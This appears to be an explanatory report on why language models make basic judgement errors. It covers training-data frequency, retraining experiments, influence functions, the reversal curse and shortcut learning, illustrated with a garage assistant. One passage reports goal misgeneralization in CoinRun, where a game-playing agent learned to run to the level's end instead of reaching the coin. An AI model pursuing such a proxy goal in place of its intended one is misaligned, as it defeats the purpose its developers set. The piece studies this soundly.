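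Facts that few people write about may also be harder for other reasons, so the researchers added a retraining check. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the questions that had many relevant documents in the full data. This is stronger evidence than the counts because both models answered the same questions. It shows that the documents themselves matter for recalling facts, but not how much they matter for judgement.

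Image models show a similar relationship. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often several thousand concepts appeared in the training data of 34 models that recognise or generate images. Performance on a concept improved by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds ten points, adding another ten takes a total of 10,000. A developer who repairs an image model by adding pictures of a rare warning light should therefore expect each new picture to help less than the one before.

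### When the right answer is improbable text

A model may have learned how to do a task and still fail when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because a model spends most of its training predicting the next word, they expected its accuracy to depend on how common the task is and how probable the input and the answer are. They expected this even when a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should make no difference.

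One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter of a message by the same number of places. Shifts of 13 are over 100 times more common on the internet than shifts of 12, although the method is the same. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. It decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

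The pattern held for all three predictions:

| What the researchers varied | Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy when common or probable | Accuracy when rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the task is | Translating into a version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Probability of the answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Probability of the answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
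| Probability of the input | Encoding a message with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

The answer's probability had more influence than the input's. A model that correctly reverses half of the improbable lists must have learned something about reversing lists, so missing knowledge can't fully explain its failures on the other half. Frequency in the training data seems to affect both what a model learns and whether it applies it. The car-wash error would fit this pattern, since "walk" is a likely continuation after a mention of 50 metres, but the cipher results don't test that.

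GPT-4 answered these questions without a long chain of thought. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better than GPT-4 overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

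o1 had less trouble with rare versions of a task. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately (99.9%) as from the first (100%). The gap between common and rare versions returned when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the messages were improbable, it was better at the common cipher than the rare one.

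The amount of reasoning is a useful second measurement for testers, alongside accuracy. o1 used far more tokens for the second-letter acronyms even though its accuracy hardly changed. If the garage's assistant always gives the right advice but uses three times as much reasoning for one type of job, that type of job is worth testing with harder questions.

McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect. Generating text may favour probable words at every step, including in the reasoning, or the model may select a line of reasoning because it leads to a probable answer. They could not determine which explanation applies because the model's reasoning was hidden. Nobody seems to have published the full set of tests on 2026 reasoning models, so it is unclear how much of this sensitivity remains.

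### Rare words and general rules

If a model has learned a rule, it should apply the rule to words it has rarely seen. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests this with grammar. Each test item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

They took 67 kinds of grammatical contrast from an existing test, BLiMP. For each kind, they generated 1,000 sentence pairs with common words, 1,000 with rare words and 1,000 with extremely rare words. The common words occur about 3 to 300 times per million words of English, and the extremely rare ones once in roughly 6 to 60 million.

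All seven pretrained models assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with rare words, but they still usually gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points from common words to extremely rare ones in the least affected model (from 78.1% to 77.5%) and by 2.6 points in the most affected (from 78.6% to 76.0%).

The average hides large differences between contrasts. These became clearest when the researchers asked the models outright whether each sentence was acceptable:

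| Contrast | Accuracy with common words | Change with extremely rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
| Whether a verb can be passive | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
| Whether a verb can do without an object | 87.0% | −14.4 points |
| Whether a verb agrees with its subject when another noun comes between them | 82.3% | +5.0 points |

The contrasts that models did worse on depend on facts about individual words. To correctly judge that "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable and "Splicers weren't flounced" isn't, a model needs to have learned that people readjust things but don't flounce them. Agreement doesn't depend on such facts, because a word's ending usually shows whether it is singular or plural. Rare words may even have helped with agreement by removing misleading associations, such as the one that makes "the man bags" look like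 a phrase about a kind of bag.

This resembles the difference between arbitrary facts and facts that follow a rule. How a particular verb behaves is partly arbitrary, and models do worse when they have had few chances to learn it. For the garage example, this distinction suggests testing separately whether the assistant knows what an unusual service involves and whether it knows that the car has to be there for physical work on it. Rarity should be a bigger problem for knowledge of the service.

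Not all of the lost accuracy reflects gaps in the models. Three native speakers of English judged 720 of the pairs. On the contrasts where models got worse, people's accuracy on the pairs they decided also fell, from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with extremely rare ones. They declined to decide on 32.5% of the pairs with extremely rare words. Counting those as failures, people got about 59% right, which means that many mistakes on these pairs wouldn't qualify as basic judgement errors. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three people chose the expected answer, the models' drop in accuracy shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

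The researchers also checked whether the words in each sentence usually occur together. In the original BLiMP, 9.3% of the word pairs they extracted, such as a verb and its object, were absent from a large collection of American English. In the versions with extremely rare words, 86.3% were absent, but average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower. The collection is far smaller than the models' training data, so some of the absent pairs may have appeared in training. Even so, the small drop in accuracy gives little support to the idea that a model can judge only word combinations it has seen.

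### How to search for a gap

If the assistant uses a model with public training data, such as one of the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, the tester can count how often a phrase appears in that data. Search indexes for several large collections can count a phrase among trillions of tokens within seconds.

The harder part is deciding what to count. A data gap in the wheel-alignment case could mean a shortage of at least two things:

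- Text that states or implies the fact, such as "I left the car with them for a wheel alignment".
- Text in which somebody uses the fact to make a decision, such as "It's only round the corner, but I had to drive because they needed the car".

The tester should also count text that supports the competing pattern, in which people walk because a place is close, since the error may depend on the balance between the two patterns. In the work on HANS described earlier, far more training examples fitted the shortcut than contradicted it, an imbalance that a search for the grammatical rule itself would have missed.

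Punto Informatico attributed the car-wash error to the fact that nobody writes about how to get a car to a car wash. This explanation could be tested in the same way. Phrases such as "took the car to the car wash" are probably common in stories and online reviews. Nobody seems to have published a count of these phrases, or of the rarer passages in which someone drives a short distance because the purpose of the trip requires it.

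A search can go as follows:

1. Search for several wordings of each kind of text, including everyday ones such as "drop the car off".
2. Read a random sample of the matches and work out what share is relevant. Suppose 40,000 documents match and 6 out of a sample of 200 are relevant. That is 3%, or about 1,200 documents, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from roughly 400 to 2,600.
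3. Do the same for similar jobs that the assistant handles correctly, such as fitting tyres.
4. Compare error rates with counts across as many jobs as possible. If the assistant fails on common jobs as often as on rare ones, rarity is a poor explanation.
5. Use the human baseline to check that the rare jobs aren't simply harder to understand.

The third step is easy to skip. If the assistant does well on another job with only a dozen relevant documents, then finding a dozen about wheel alignment doesn't alone explain the failure. A tester who skips this comparison may conclude that a dozen is too few.

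Another approach starts from the assistant's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of OLMo models for passages that match the model's output word for word. Within seconds, it finds the longest matching stretches, keeps those that are long and unusual, and shows the documents they come from, most relevant first.

If the assistant writes "it's a short walk, so leave the car at home", the tool might find that sentence in dozens of travel guides. The tester would then suspect that the assistant is repeating advice written for tourists. But Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. The model might have written the same words without it. The tool also can't find a document that expresses the same idea in different words.

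### When the data are closed

Most companies keep the training data of their leading models private, so the garage probably can't count anything in that data. It can still get indirect evidence.

Public text can substitute for private training data. White and Arase used a general list of English word frequencies because they didn't have word counts from the models' training data. They checked whether the models gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, and all of the pretrained ones did. This supports using the list for ordinary words, but it would be less reliable for specialist topics, where a developer may have bought or generated extra data.

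The tester can also compare questions about common and rare jobs. Getting new tyres and having a tow bar fitted both require the car, but people probably write much more about tyres. If the assistant fails only on the tow bar, it may lack knowledge about that job. If it fails equally on both, the tester should look for something that affects all such questions, such as the short distance. As before, each job needs a matched version that doesn't require the car, such as collecting a tow bar in a box.

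A third option is to find an open model that makes the same error and search its training data. If that data contains plenty of relevant text, a data gap becomes a less convincing explanation for the private model's error too. The search can't establish what is in the private data, because the open model's developers will have made different choices.

The garage can also ask the developer for a count and a sample of the training texts that match an exact description. A broad question like "Is there anything about cars in the training data?" isn't useful, because the answer will always be yes.

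### Why a count is not a cause

A lower score on rare items could result from any of several differences between rare and common items. People tend to write about rare repairs in technical language, for readers who already know the basics. Rare words also break into more tokens, and rare topics are less likely to come up in post-training. On common questions, contamination can raise the score, because the test question itself may be among the matches in the training data.

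Word searches also miss relevant text. A story in which somebody walks to the garage, realises the car is still at home and goes back for it would teach a model that the car has to be at the garage, without mentioning wheel alignment. So would text about taking a bicycle to be repaired or a dog to the vet, if the model can generalise from these to cars. A count of zero for "drive to a wheel alignment" and a count of 10,000 for "wheel alignment" are therefore both weak evidence about whether there is a gap.

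Counts of relevant training documents are most convincing for isolated facts, where Kandpal and colleagues backed them up by removing documents and retraining. Everyday judgement draws on many scattered passages, and a search can't find them all. To find out whether particular passages matter, a researcher has to estimate their effect on the model with influence functions or change the data and retrain.

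## Changing the training data to test the explanation

Suppose a search of the training data finds only a dozen documents about taking a car for a wheel alignment, and the assistant makes a mistake about this errand. We can't tell from the count alone whether the shortage caused the mistake.

Controlled retraining can test whether particular passages in the training data affect how often a model makes an error. A researcher trains two models that differ only in whether their training data includes those passages, then gives both the same questions. If the model trained without the passages makes the error more often, the wording and difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference. Kandpal and colleagues used this method to support their count-based findings about quiz facts, and other researchers have since applied it to knowledge that follows rules.

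### Setting up the comparison

A controlled retraining study has five steps:

1. Describe the suspect passages precisely enough for a program to find them, and check by hand how many it misses.
2. Remove them and train a new model from scratch, with the same settings and, if possible, the same starting weights and order of text.
3. Train a control model on data from which an equal amount of other text is missing. Pick that text at random, but match it to the suspect passages in length and in how common its words are.
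4. Test all the models on questions that played no part in choosing the passages.
5. Repeat everything with different starting weights, because two training runs on identical data also give slightly different models.

The control matters because removing any text can make a model a little worse. Suppose a model scores 80% after training on all the data, 78% after a random removal and 65% after the targeted one. Of the 15-point drop after the targeted removal, two points then come from having less text and 13 from losing the suspect passages.

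In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) studied why models avoid sentences such as "Tom laughed me". One theory is that learners keep seeing "Tom made me laugh" instead and conclude that the shorter version must be wrong. To test this, they trained some models on conversations with children after removing every sentence that used a given verb in the "made me laugh" pattern. For other models, they removed the same number of sentences that used the verb in other ways.

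According to the theory, the first group should have assigned a higher probability to "Tom laughed me", but it assigned a lower one. Verbs like "boil" allow both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from such verbs that the two patterns go together. Text that seems to warn against an error can therefore make the error more likely.

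The choice of measure can also affect the result. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found support for the theory, both in counts and in an experiment that trained models further with altered frequencies. The paper measured the gap in probability between the odd sentence and the normal one. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that has seen fewer normal sentences finds those less probable, so the gap can shrink even if the probability of the odd sentence hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore report the probability of each sentence separately.

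### A phrase that models learned without seeing it

English speakers say "a beautiful five days", although "a" doesn't normally go with a plural. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model can learn this construction without examples of it in the training text. Their training text had about 100 million words, and their program found 2,448 examples in it, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained models with and without these examples, and repeated some of the remaining text so that every model was trained on the same amount.

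The test used about 2,000 new sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. To pass an item, a model had to rank the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would pass 6.25% of the items (0.5⁴). Models trained on all the text passed about 70%, compared with 47% for models trained on text without the construction.

The missing examples therefore mattered, but the models still did fairly well without them. The program may have overlooked some examples, and the models may have learned from those. Misra and Mahowald checked this by adding 300 examples with scrambled word order to the training text, more than they thought the program could have missed. The models' scores hardly changed, so a few stray examples are unlikely to explain the 47%.

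The models seem to have learned the construction from more common, related phrases. Some of these also combine "a" with a plural ("a few days"), and others treat a plural amount as a single thing ("five miles is a long way to go"). When Misra and Mahowald removed these related phrases as well, the models assigned the unseen construction a 36.5% lower likelihood on average. Removing more than 570,000 other utterances at random had much less effect.

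The researchers also split the 2,448 examples into two halves, one with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns and one that repeated the same few. Models generally learned the construction better from the varied half. Adding examples of fifty different tasks to an assistant's training data is therefore likely to be more useful than adding fifty versions of one task.

This experiment tested only grammar, but if everyday judgement works the same way, an assistant could learn from text about tyres and windscreens that the car has to be there for a wheel alignment.

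### Finding the useful text with influence functions

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might have helped. With influence functions, researchers can search for helpful text without guessing. These functions estimate how a model's answers would change if one training sentence were missing, without retraining the model for each sentence.

Each training sentence pushes the model's weights in some direction, namely the one that would make the sentence more probable. For any test question, there is also a direction that would improve the answer. If the two directions are similar, the sentence probably helped with that question, and if they are opposed, it probably did harm. In symbols, removing sentence *i* changes the penalty on the test question by about

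(1/*N*) × *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of training sentences, *g*ᵢ describes how the penalty on training sentence *i* changes as each weight changes, and *q* does the same for the test question. A positive result means that the penalty on the test question would rise without the sentence, so the sentence helped. *H* describes how strongly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. One sentence has little effect on weights that thousands of others hold in place, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for this. For a model with 67 million weights, *H* would be a table with more than four quadrillion entries, so researchers use an approximation.

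In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined this method with retraining. They studied 15 points of grammar from BLiMP, the test that White and Arase later adapted. One item contrasts "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" with the same sentence ending in "herself".

For each point, the researchers ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence and set aside any that contained the construction itself. They called the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences "indirect evidence", removed them from the training data, and trained a new model from the same starting weights. For a control model, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length, with similarly common words.

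They did this with five sets of starting weights, which gave 75 comparisons. In all 75, accuracy fell further without the indirect evidence. The extra drop, averaged over the five models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points depending on the point of grammar, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points but on the others by only 0.3, so the removed sentences helped mainly with that point of grammar.

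One influential sentence for the "themselves" example was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a plural subject and a matching pronoun, but not the clause about Victoria that makes the test item tricky. In general, the influential sentences resembled the test items more in structure than in vocabulary. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test items did less damage than removing the influential ones. A median of only 5.7% of the most influential sentences contained the construction.

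This is a problem for the word searches described earlier. A tester who counts documents that mention wheel alignment may be counting the less useful part of the evidence and missing most of the rest.

The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. The largest drops generally came from points that the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored only 31% when trained on all the data. The researchers didn't check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. They used the influence scores only to choose the sentences, and had to retrain the models to find out how far accuracy would fall.

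### "Let alone": the form without the meaning

Models can also learn the form of a phrase from sparse data without learning its meaning. For example, "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the same 100 million words that Misra and Mahowald used. "Let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times in that data.

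They tested three rules about form. "Let alone" normally needs a negative ("I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" is wrong), it can't join two complete clauses, and it can't appear in sentences that begin like "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that...". To test meaning, they followed the crate sentence with a statement about which crate was heavier, and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct statement than to the reverse. Each item had two versions with the colours swapped, and the model had to get both right, so guessing would score 25%.

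The researchers also removed text and retrained:

| Text removed before training | Needs a negative | Can't join clauses | Can't follow "It is" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone" and three similar phrases | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| Those phrases and simple comparisons ("more than") | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 11.2% |
| Every sentence with the word "let" or "alone" | 62.9% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

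Models trained without any examples of the phrase still handled the form almost perfectly, but models trained without the two words at all did not. None of the models learned the meaning. A score of 4.9% is far below chance, but the models gave the right and wrong statements nearly equal probabilities, so the score doesn't mean they had learned the opposite meaning. A slight tendency to repeat the colours in the order just mentioned could be enough to make a model get both versions of an item wrong.

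GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the same items. It was much larger than the small models, was trained on much more text, and had been through post-training. Any of these could explain the difference.

More text is a plausible explanation, because there were fewer than 300 examples and few of them may have made clear which of the two things ranked higher. But people learn the phrase from a similar amount of language, so the amount of text can't be the full explanation for every kind of learner. Model size is also plausible, since the small models had only 97 million weights. Post-training could have taught GPT-4.1 to answer questions about what a sentence implies, even if the pretrained model already had the knowledge.

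Scivetti and colleagues also tested the models differently. They compared sentence probabilities for the small models, but told GPT-4.1 that it had to understand the "let alone" construction and asked it to choose A or B. Sentence probabilities may not reveal everything a pretrained model has learned, and the instruction might have helped GPT-4.1.

Separating these explanations would take models that differ in one respect at a time, such as a large model trained on the same 100 million words and a small model trained on far more text. Testing a large pretrained model on the same questions before and after post-training would show what post-training adds. The study includes none of these comparisons, so the jump from 4.9% to 94.0% shows only that the meaning can be learned, not which difference is responsible.

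The meaning test is more relevant to the garage example, because deciding whether to bring the car depends on what a request implies. Studies of grammar may therefore overstate how well models can use related text to fill gaps in everyday judgement.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail on a fact that its training data do contain, if the data give it in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, demonstrated this with invented facts, which no model could have seen before. They gave pretrained models further training on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the same order. They then asked about the facts in both directions. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, got these scores:

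| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed the film, the model gave Daphne Barrington's name no higher a probability than a random name from the data. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on other facts in both orders. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt. So these models could make the inference, but not from facts stored in their weights.

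In a second experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 to name parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is probably because people write about celebrities' parents mostly in articles about the celebrities.

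This second result is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI could check the order in which GPT-4's training data stated these facts. Post-training may also have made the model less likely to identify private individuals, although Llama models without post-training showed the same imbalance. Few people could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son either, so this isn't a basic judgement error. But it does show that a model can give a fact in answer to one question and fail to give it in answer to another.

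A fair test also needs the reversed statement to be true. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a true statement. For example, every tyre change needs the car, but some jobs that need the car aren't tyre changes.

### What reversed training data achieved

If the failure comes from a direction missing in the training data, adding that direction should help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once in normal order and once with the words reversed. They kept the words within each name in order, so a reversed sentence might begin with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and end with "Cruise".

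On a toy task with invented names, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% to 100%. For 100,000 invented biographies, accuracy rose from 0% to about 99% when the question gave all the person's biographical details and asked for the full name, but stayed near zero when the question gave only a date of birth.

Reversed data helped much less with real knowledge. The researchers pretrained a model with 1.4 billion weights and asked it to name celebrities given their parents' names. Reversed data raised its accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6% on a single attempt, and from 3.9% to 10.4% when any of ten attempts could count. These scores are still poor, but the model was small and also did badly in the normal direction, so it may not have learned most of these facts.

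### Why the order matters

Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that B becomes more probable after A. That step doesn't require the model to predict A from B, so it may never learn to.

Results from models with a different kind of pretraining fit this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was pretrained to fill in blanks, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got 0%.

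In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested the idea more directly. They trained models to predict hidden words in sentences that gave a fact in one order only. When they sometimes hid the name that came first, one type of model got between 60% and 100% of the reversed questions right on three sets of facts. When they never hid it, accuracy was 0% on all three. The sentences were the same in both cases, so the difference came from which words the model was trained to predict.

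The researchers then looked inside the models that could answer in both directions. The activity patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored them as two separate entries. The researchers' method could detect only simple relationships between the patterns, so a more complicated link may exist.

Other researchers think that a model can learn to connect the two directions. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) attributes better reversal to an internal structure in which a grid of numbers stands for a relation and links the two things it relates, and can work in either direction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view that next-word prediction makes the failure unavoidable. With a modest change to the training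 data, called an identity bridge, a model with one billion weights got 50% of reversed questions right, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

These accounts differ on whether a model can store a single fact that it can use in both directions, but in all of them word order isn't the only cause. The same sentences can be enough for one training method and leave a gap for another, so finding the fact in the data doesn't rule out a data gap. For the garage, a sensible precaution is to include both "A wheel alignment needs the car" and "Jobs that need the car include wheel alignment" in any new training text, and to test the model in both directions afterwards.

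### Gaps that new examples filled

A researcher can also test an explanation by adding the examples that seem to be missing and seeing whether the error goes away. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with a game-playing system in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right, and the program that controls it earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

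When the researchers moved the coin, the program often steered the character past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over gaps and avoid enemies, so it hadn't lost its skill at the game. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the data favoured one over the other.

The researchers then moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. The new programs ran past the coin less often, and even less often as that share grew. Only the levels with a moved coin could show the difference between the two rules. Similarly, the garage's assistant may need examples of short trips for which the customer has to drive.

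*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in models that match pictures with text. Captions normally state what a picture shows and rarely what is absent. Many models did no better than chance when choosing the right caption from options such as "a street with cars but no people".

The researchers further trained CLIP, a widely used model, on millions of computer-written captions that included negation. Its success at finding pictures from descriptions with negation rose by 10%, and its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose by 28%. These gains are substantial, but the training did not remove the problem.

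Adding examples gives weaker evidence about the cause than removing them. An improvement might mean that the model learned something new, or that the examples prompted it to use what it already knew. The added examples may also teach another shortcut, as when BERT learned from HANS-like examples to answer "no" to passive sentences. New examples also haven't always closed a gap, as with the Go programs discussed in the section on repair.

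A tester with an open model can reduce this uncertainty by training a control model on the same number of unrelated examples. The test questions should cover jobs that the added examples leave out, and each question should have a matched version that doesn't need the car.

### Most of the retrained models are small

The models trained from scratch in these studies were small, mainly because training takes so much computing. Those of Dai and colleagues had 67 million weights, those of Scivetti and colleagues 97 million and those of Wang and colleagues 115 million. Berglund and colleagues used GPT-3, which had 175 billion, but they only gave it some further training. Training the 270 small models that Dai and colleagues needed to check their method took about 5,700 hours on specialised chips.

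Results from small models may partly carry over to large ones. Dai and colleagues cite Khaddaj and colleagues, who found that the choice of training data affects small and large models in related ways. But they also cite Grosse and colleagues, who found that the text with the most influence on larger models shares fewer words with the question. A large model may therefore learn from differently worded text that a small one can't use, so a gap in the training data that causes errors in a small model might not cause them in a large one.

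None of these studies removed everyday advice from a model's training data. A direct test of the car-wash explanation would be to remove passages in which someone drives a short distance because the errand requires it, retrain the model, and compare it with one trained without a matched random sample. Nobody seems to have done this, even with a small model.

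## Causes other than missing data

A model can make a basic judgement error even when its training data contain what it needed. Errors with other causes usually show different signs from those caused by missing data, and adding more examples may not be the best way to fix them.

### When training leaves the rule open

A model can learn a shortcut instead of the right rule when both score equally well in training, as happened in CoinRun. Which of the two it learns can then depend on chance.

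Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the run's random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of models that differed only in their seeds. After checking that the models in each group scored about the same on an ordinary test, they ran stress tests of behaviour that test didn't cover. They call training underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test.

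One group of 50 copies of an image-recognition model averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

For language, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and trained each copy 20 times on MNLI, the collection of inference examples described earlier. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI's own test, but their scores on HANS, which penalises shortcuts, varied much more. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped avoid the shortcut.

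*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) compares 100 copies of BERT. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The right answer to every question of this type is "no", so the best copy may just have been less likely to answer "yes" to any question. Even so, the strength of the error depended on chance, since all the copies had trained on the same examples.

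D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut improves the ordinary score. One program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Any well-trained model would tend to use the marks, because they predicted the diagnosis in the training photographs.

Retraining with several random seeds helps tell these cases apart. If only some of the models make the error, the data allowed them to learn a better rule but didn't require it. If they all make it, the cause could be a data gap, a shortcut that works in training, or the design of the network. The garage can't run this test on a model it rents, but the developer could at least repeat the last stage of training.

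### Patterns that are too common

A model can also see one pattern so often that it gives the usual answer to an unusual case. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used an image program to add a leg to pictures of 91 common animals, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. After people checked the pictures, the researchers asked five leading models of the time to count the legs.

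The models correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures, but only 2.1% of those about the altered animals. When they were wrong, they gave the usual number of legs 94.1% of the time. GPT-5, tested later, scored 4.8%. People can count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, so this is a basic judgement error.

The researchers also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar images. Across all seven kinds of image, the five models averaged 17.1% accuracy. Removing the background, which gave the models fewer clues to what they were looking at, raised this to 38.1%. Writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Telling the models to rely only on what they could see raised it by only 1.9 points.

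Vo and colleagues examined a small model to find out whether information about the extra leg is lost before the answering stage. The model's vision encoder turns a picture into numbers, and a language model uses those numbers to answer. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only these numbers, and it was right 95.3% of the time. The full model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

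This suggests that the information was available but the model didn't use it. However, the image program had apparently edited only the five-legged pictures, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of editing. The full model was also only 65.5% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, so poor counting probably explains part of the failure.

An over-represented pattern should cause more errors on familiar subjects, with the assistant repeating the usual answer, whereas a data gap should cause more errors on rare subjects, with varied wrong answers. The garage could test this with a photograph of a wheel that is missing one of its five nuts. If the assistant counts five nuts on the wheel but correctly counts four loose nuts on a bench, the wheel's familiarity is probably causing the error.

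A misleading pattern can come from the image itself rather than the training data. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or lines in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The models gave the correct count for that cell only 22.4% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. The researchers invented these grids, so the models can't have memorised them.

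### When familiar words supply the answer

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests for a similar effect in text by taking questions about cause and effect and replacing the names of the things involved with symbols. For example, a question might give the rates of cancer among smokers and non-smokers, then ask whether smoking increases the chance of cancer. "Smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2, but the numbers stay the same. A model that works from the numbers should give the same answer to both versions.

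The fairest comparison uses CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that state the necessary probabilities. On questions about the effect of changing something, the average accuracy of nine large models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. The average for five smaller models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller models' accuracy fell most on topics people have strong beliefs about, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points).

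The large models lost far more on two sets of everyday questions, 29.6 points on one and 18.1 on the other. This is weaker evidence, because the program replaced every noun in those questions. For example, if "car" and "car wash" became X1 and X2, people couldn't tell whether to walk or drive either.

The replacements also damaged some of the CLadder questions. One reads "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", and another gives the probabilities of X3, but the question is about X2. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases are slightly ungrammatical but argue that this can't explain most of the drop.

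CLadder avoids this problem by including questions written with made-up words, which are hard to answer from associations but need no replacements. Two of the five smaller models gave the same answer to all or nearly all of these questions, and the other three scored close to chance. Much of their success on ordinary questions therefore seems to have come from the words' associations. These models had to answer immediately, though, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder.

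The garage can try an invented name for the job: "My car needs a velmar adjustment, which a mechanic makes to its wheels." As a control, it gives the same explanation but calls the job "wheel alignment". If the assistant gets both versions right, the explanation probably supplied something it lacked. If it gets only the invented version right, something it associates with "wheel alignment" is probably misleading it.

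### Errors copied from people

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Some of these mistakes are cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. In the framing effect, for instance, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two rates are equivalent.

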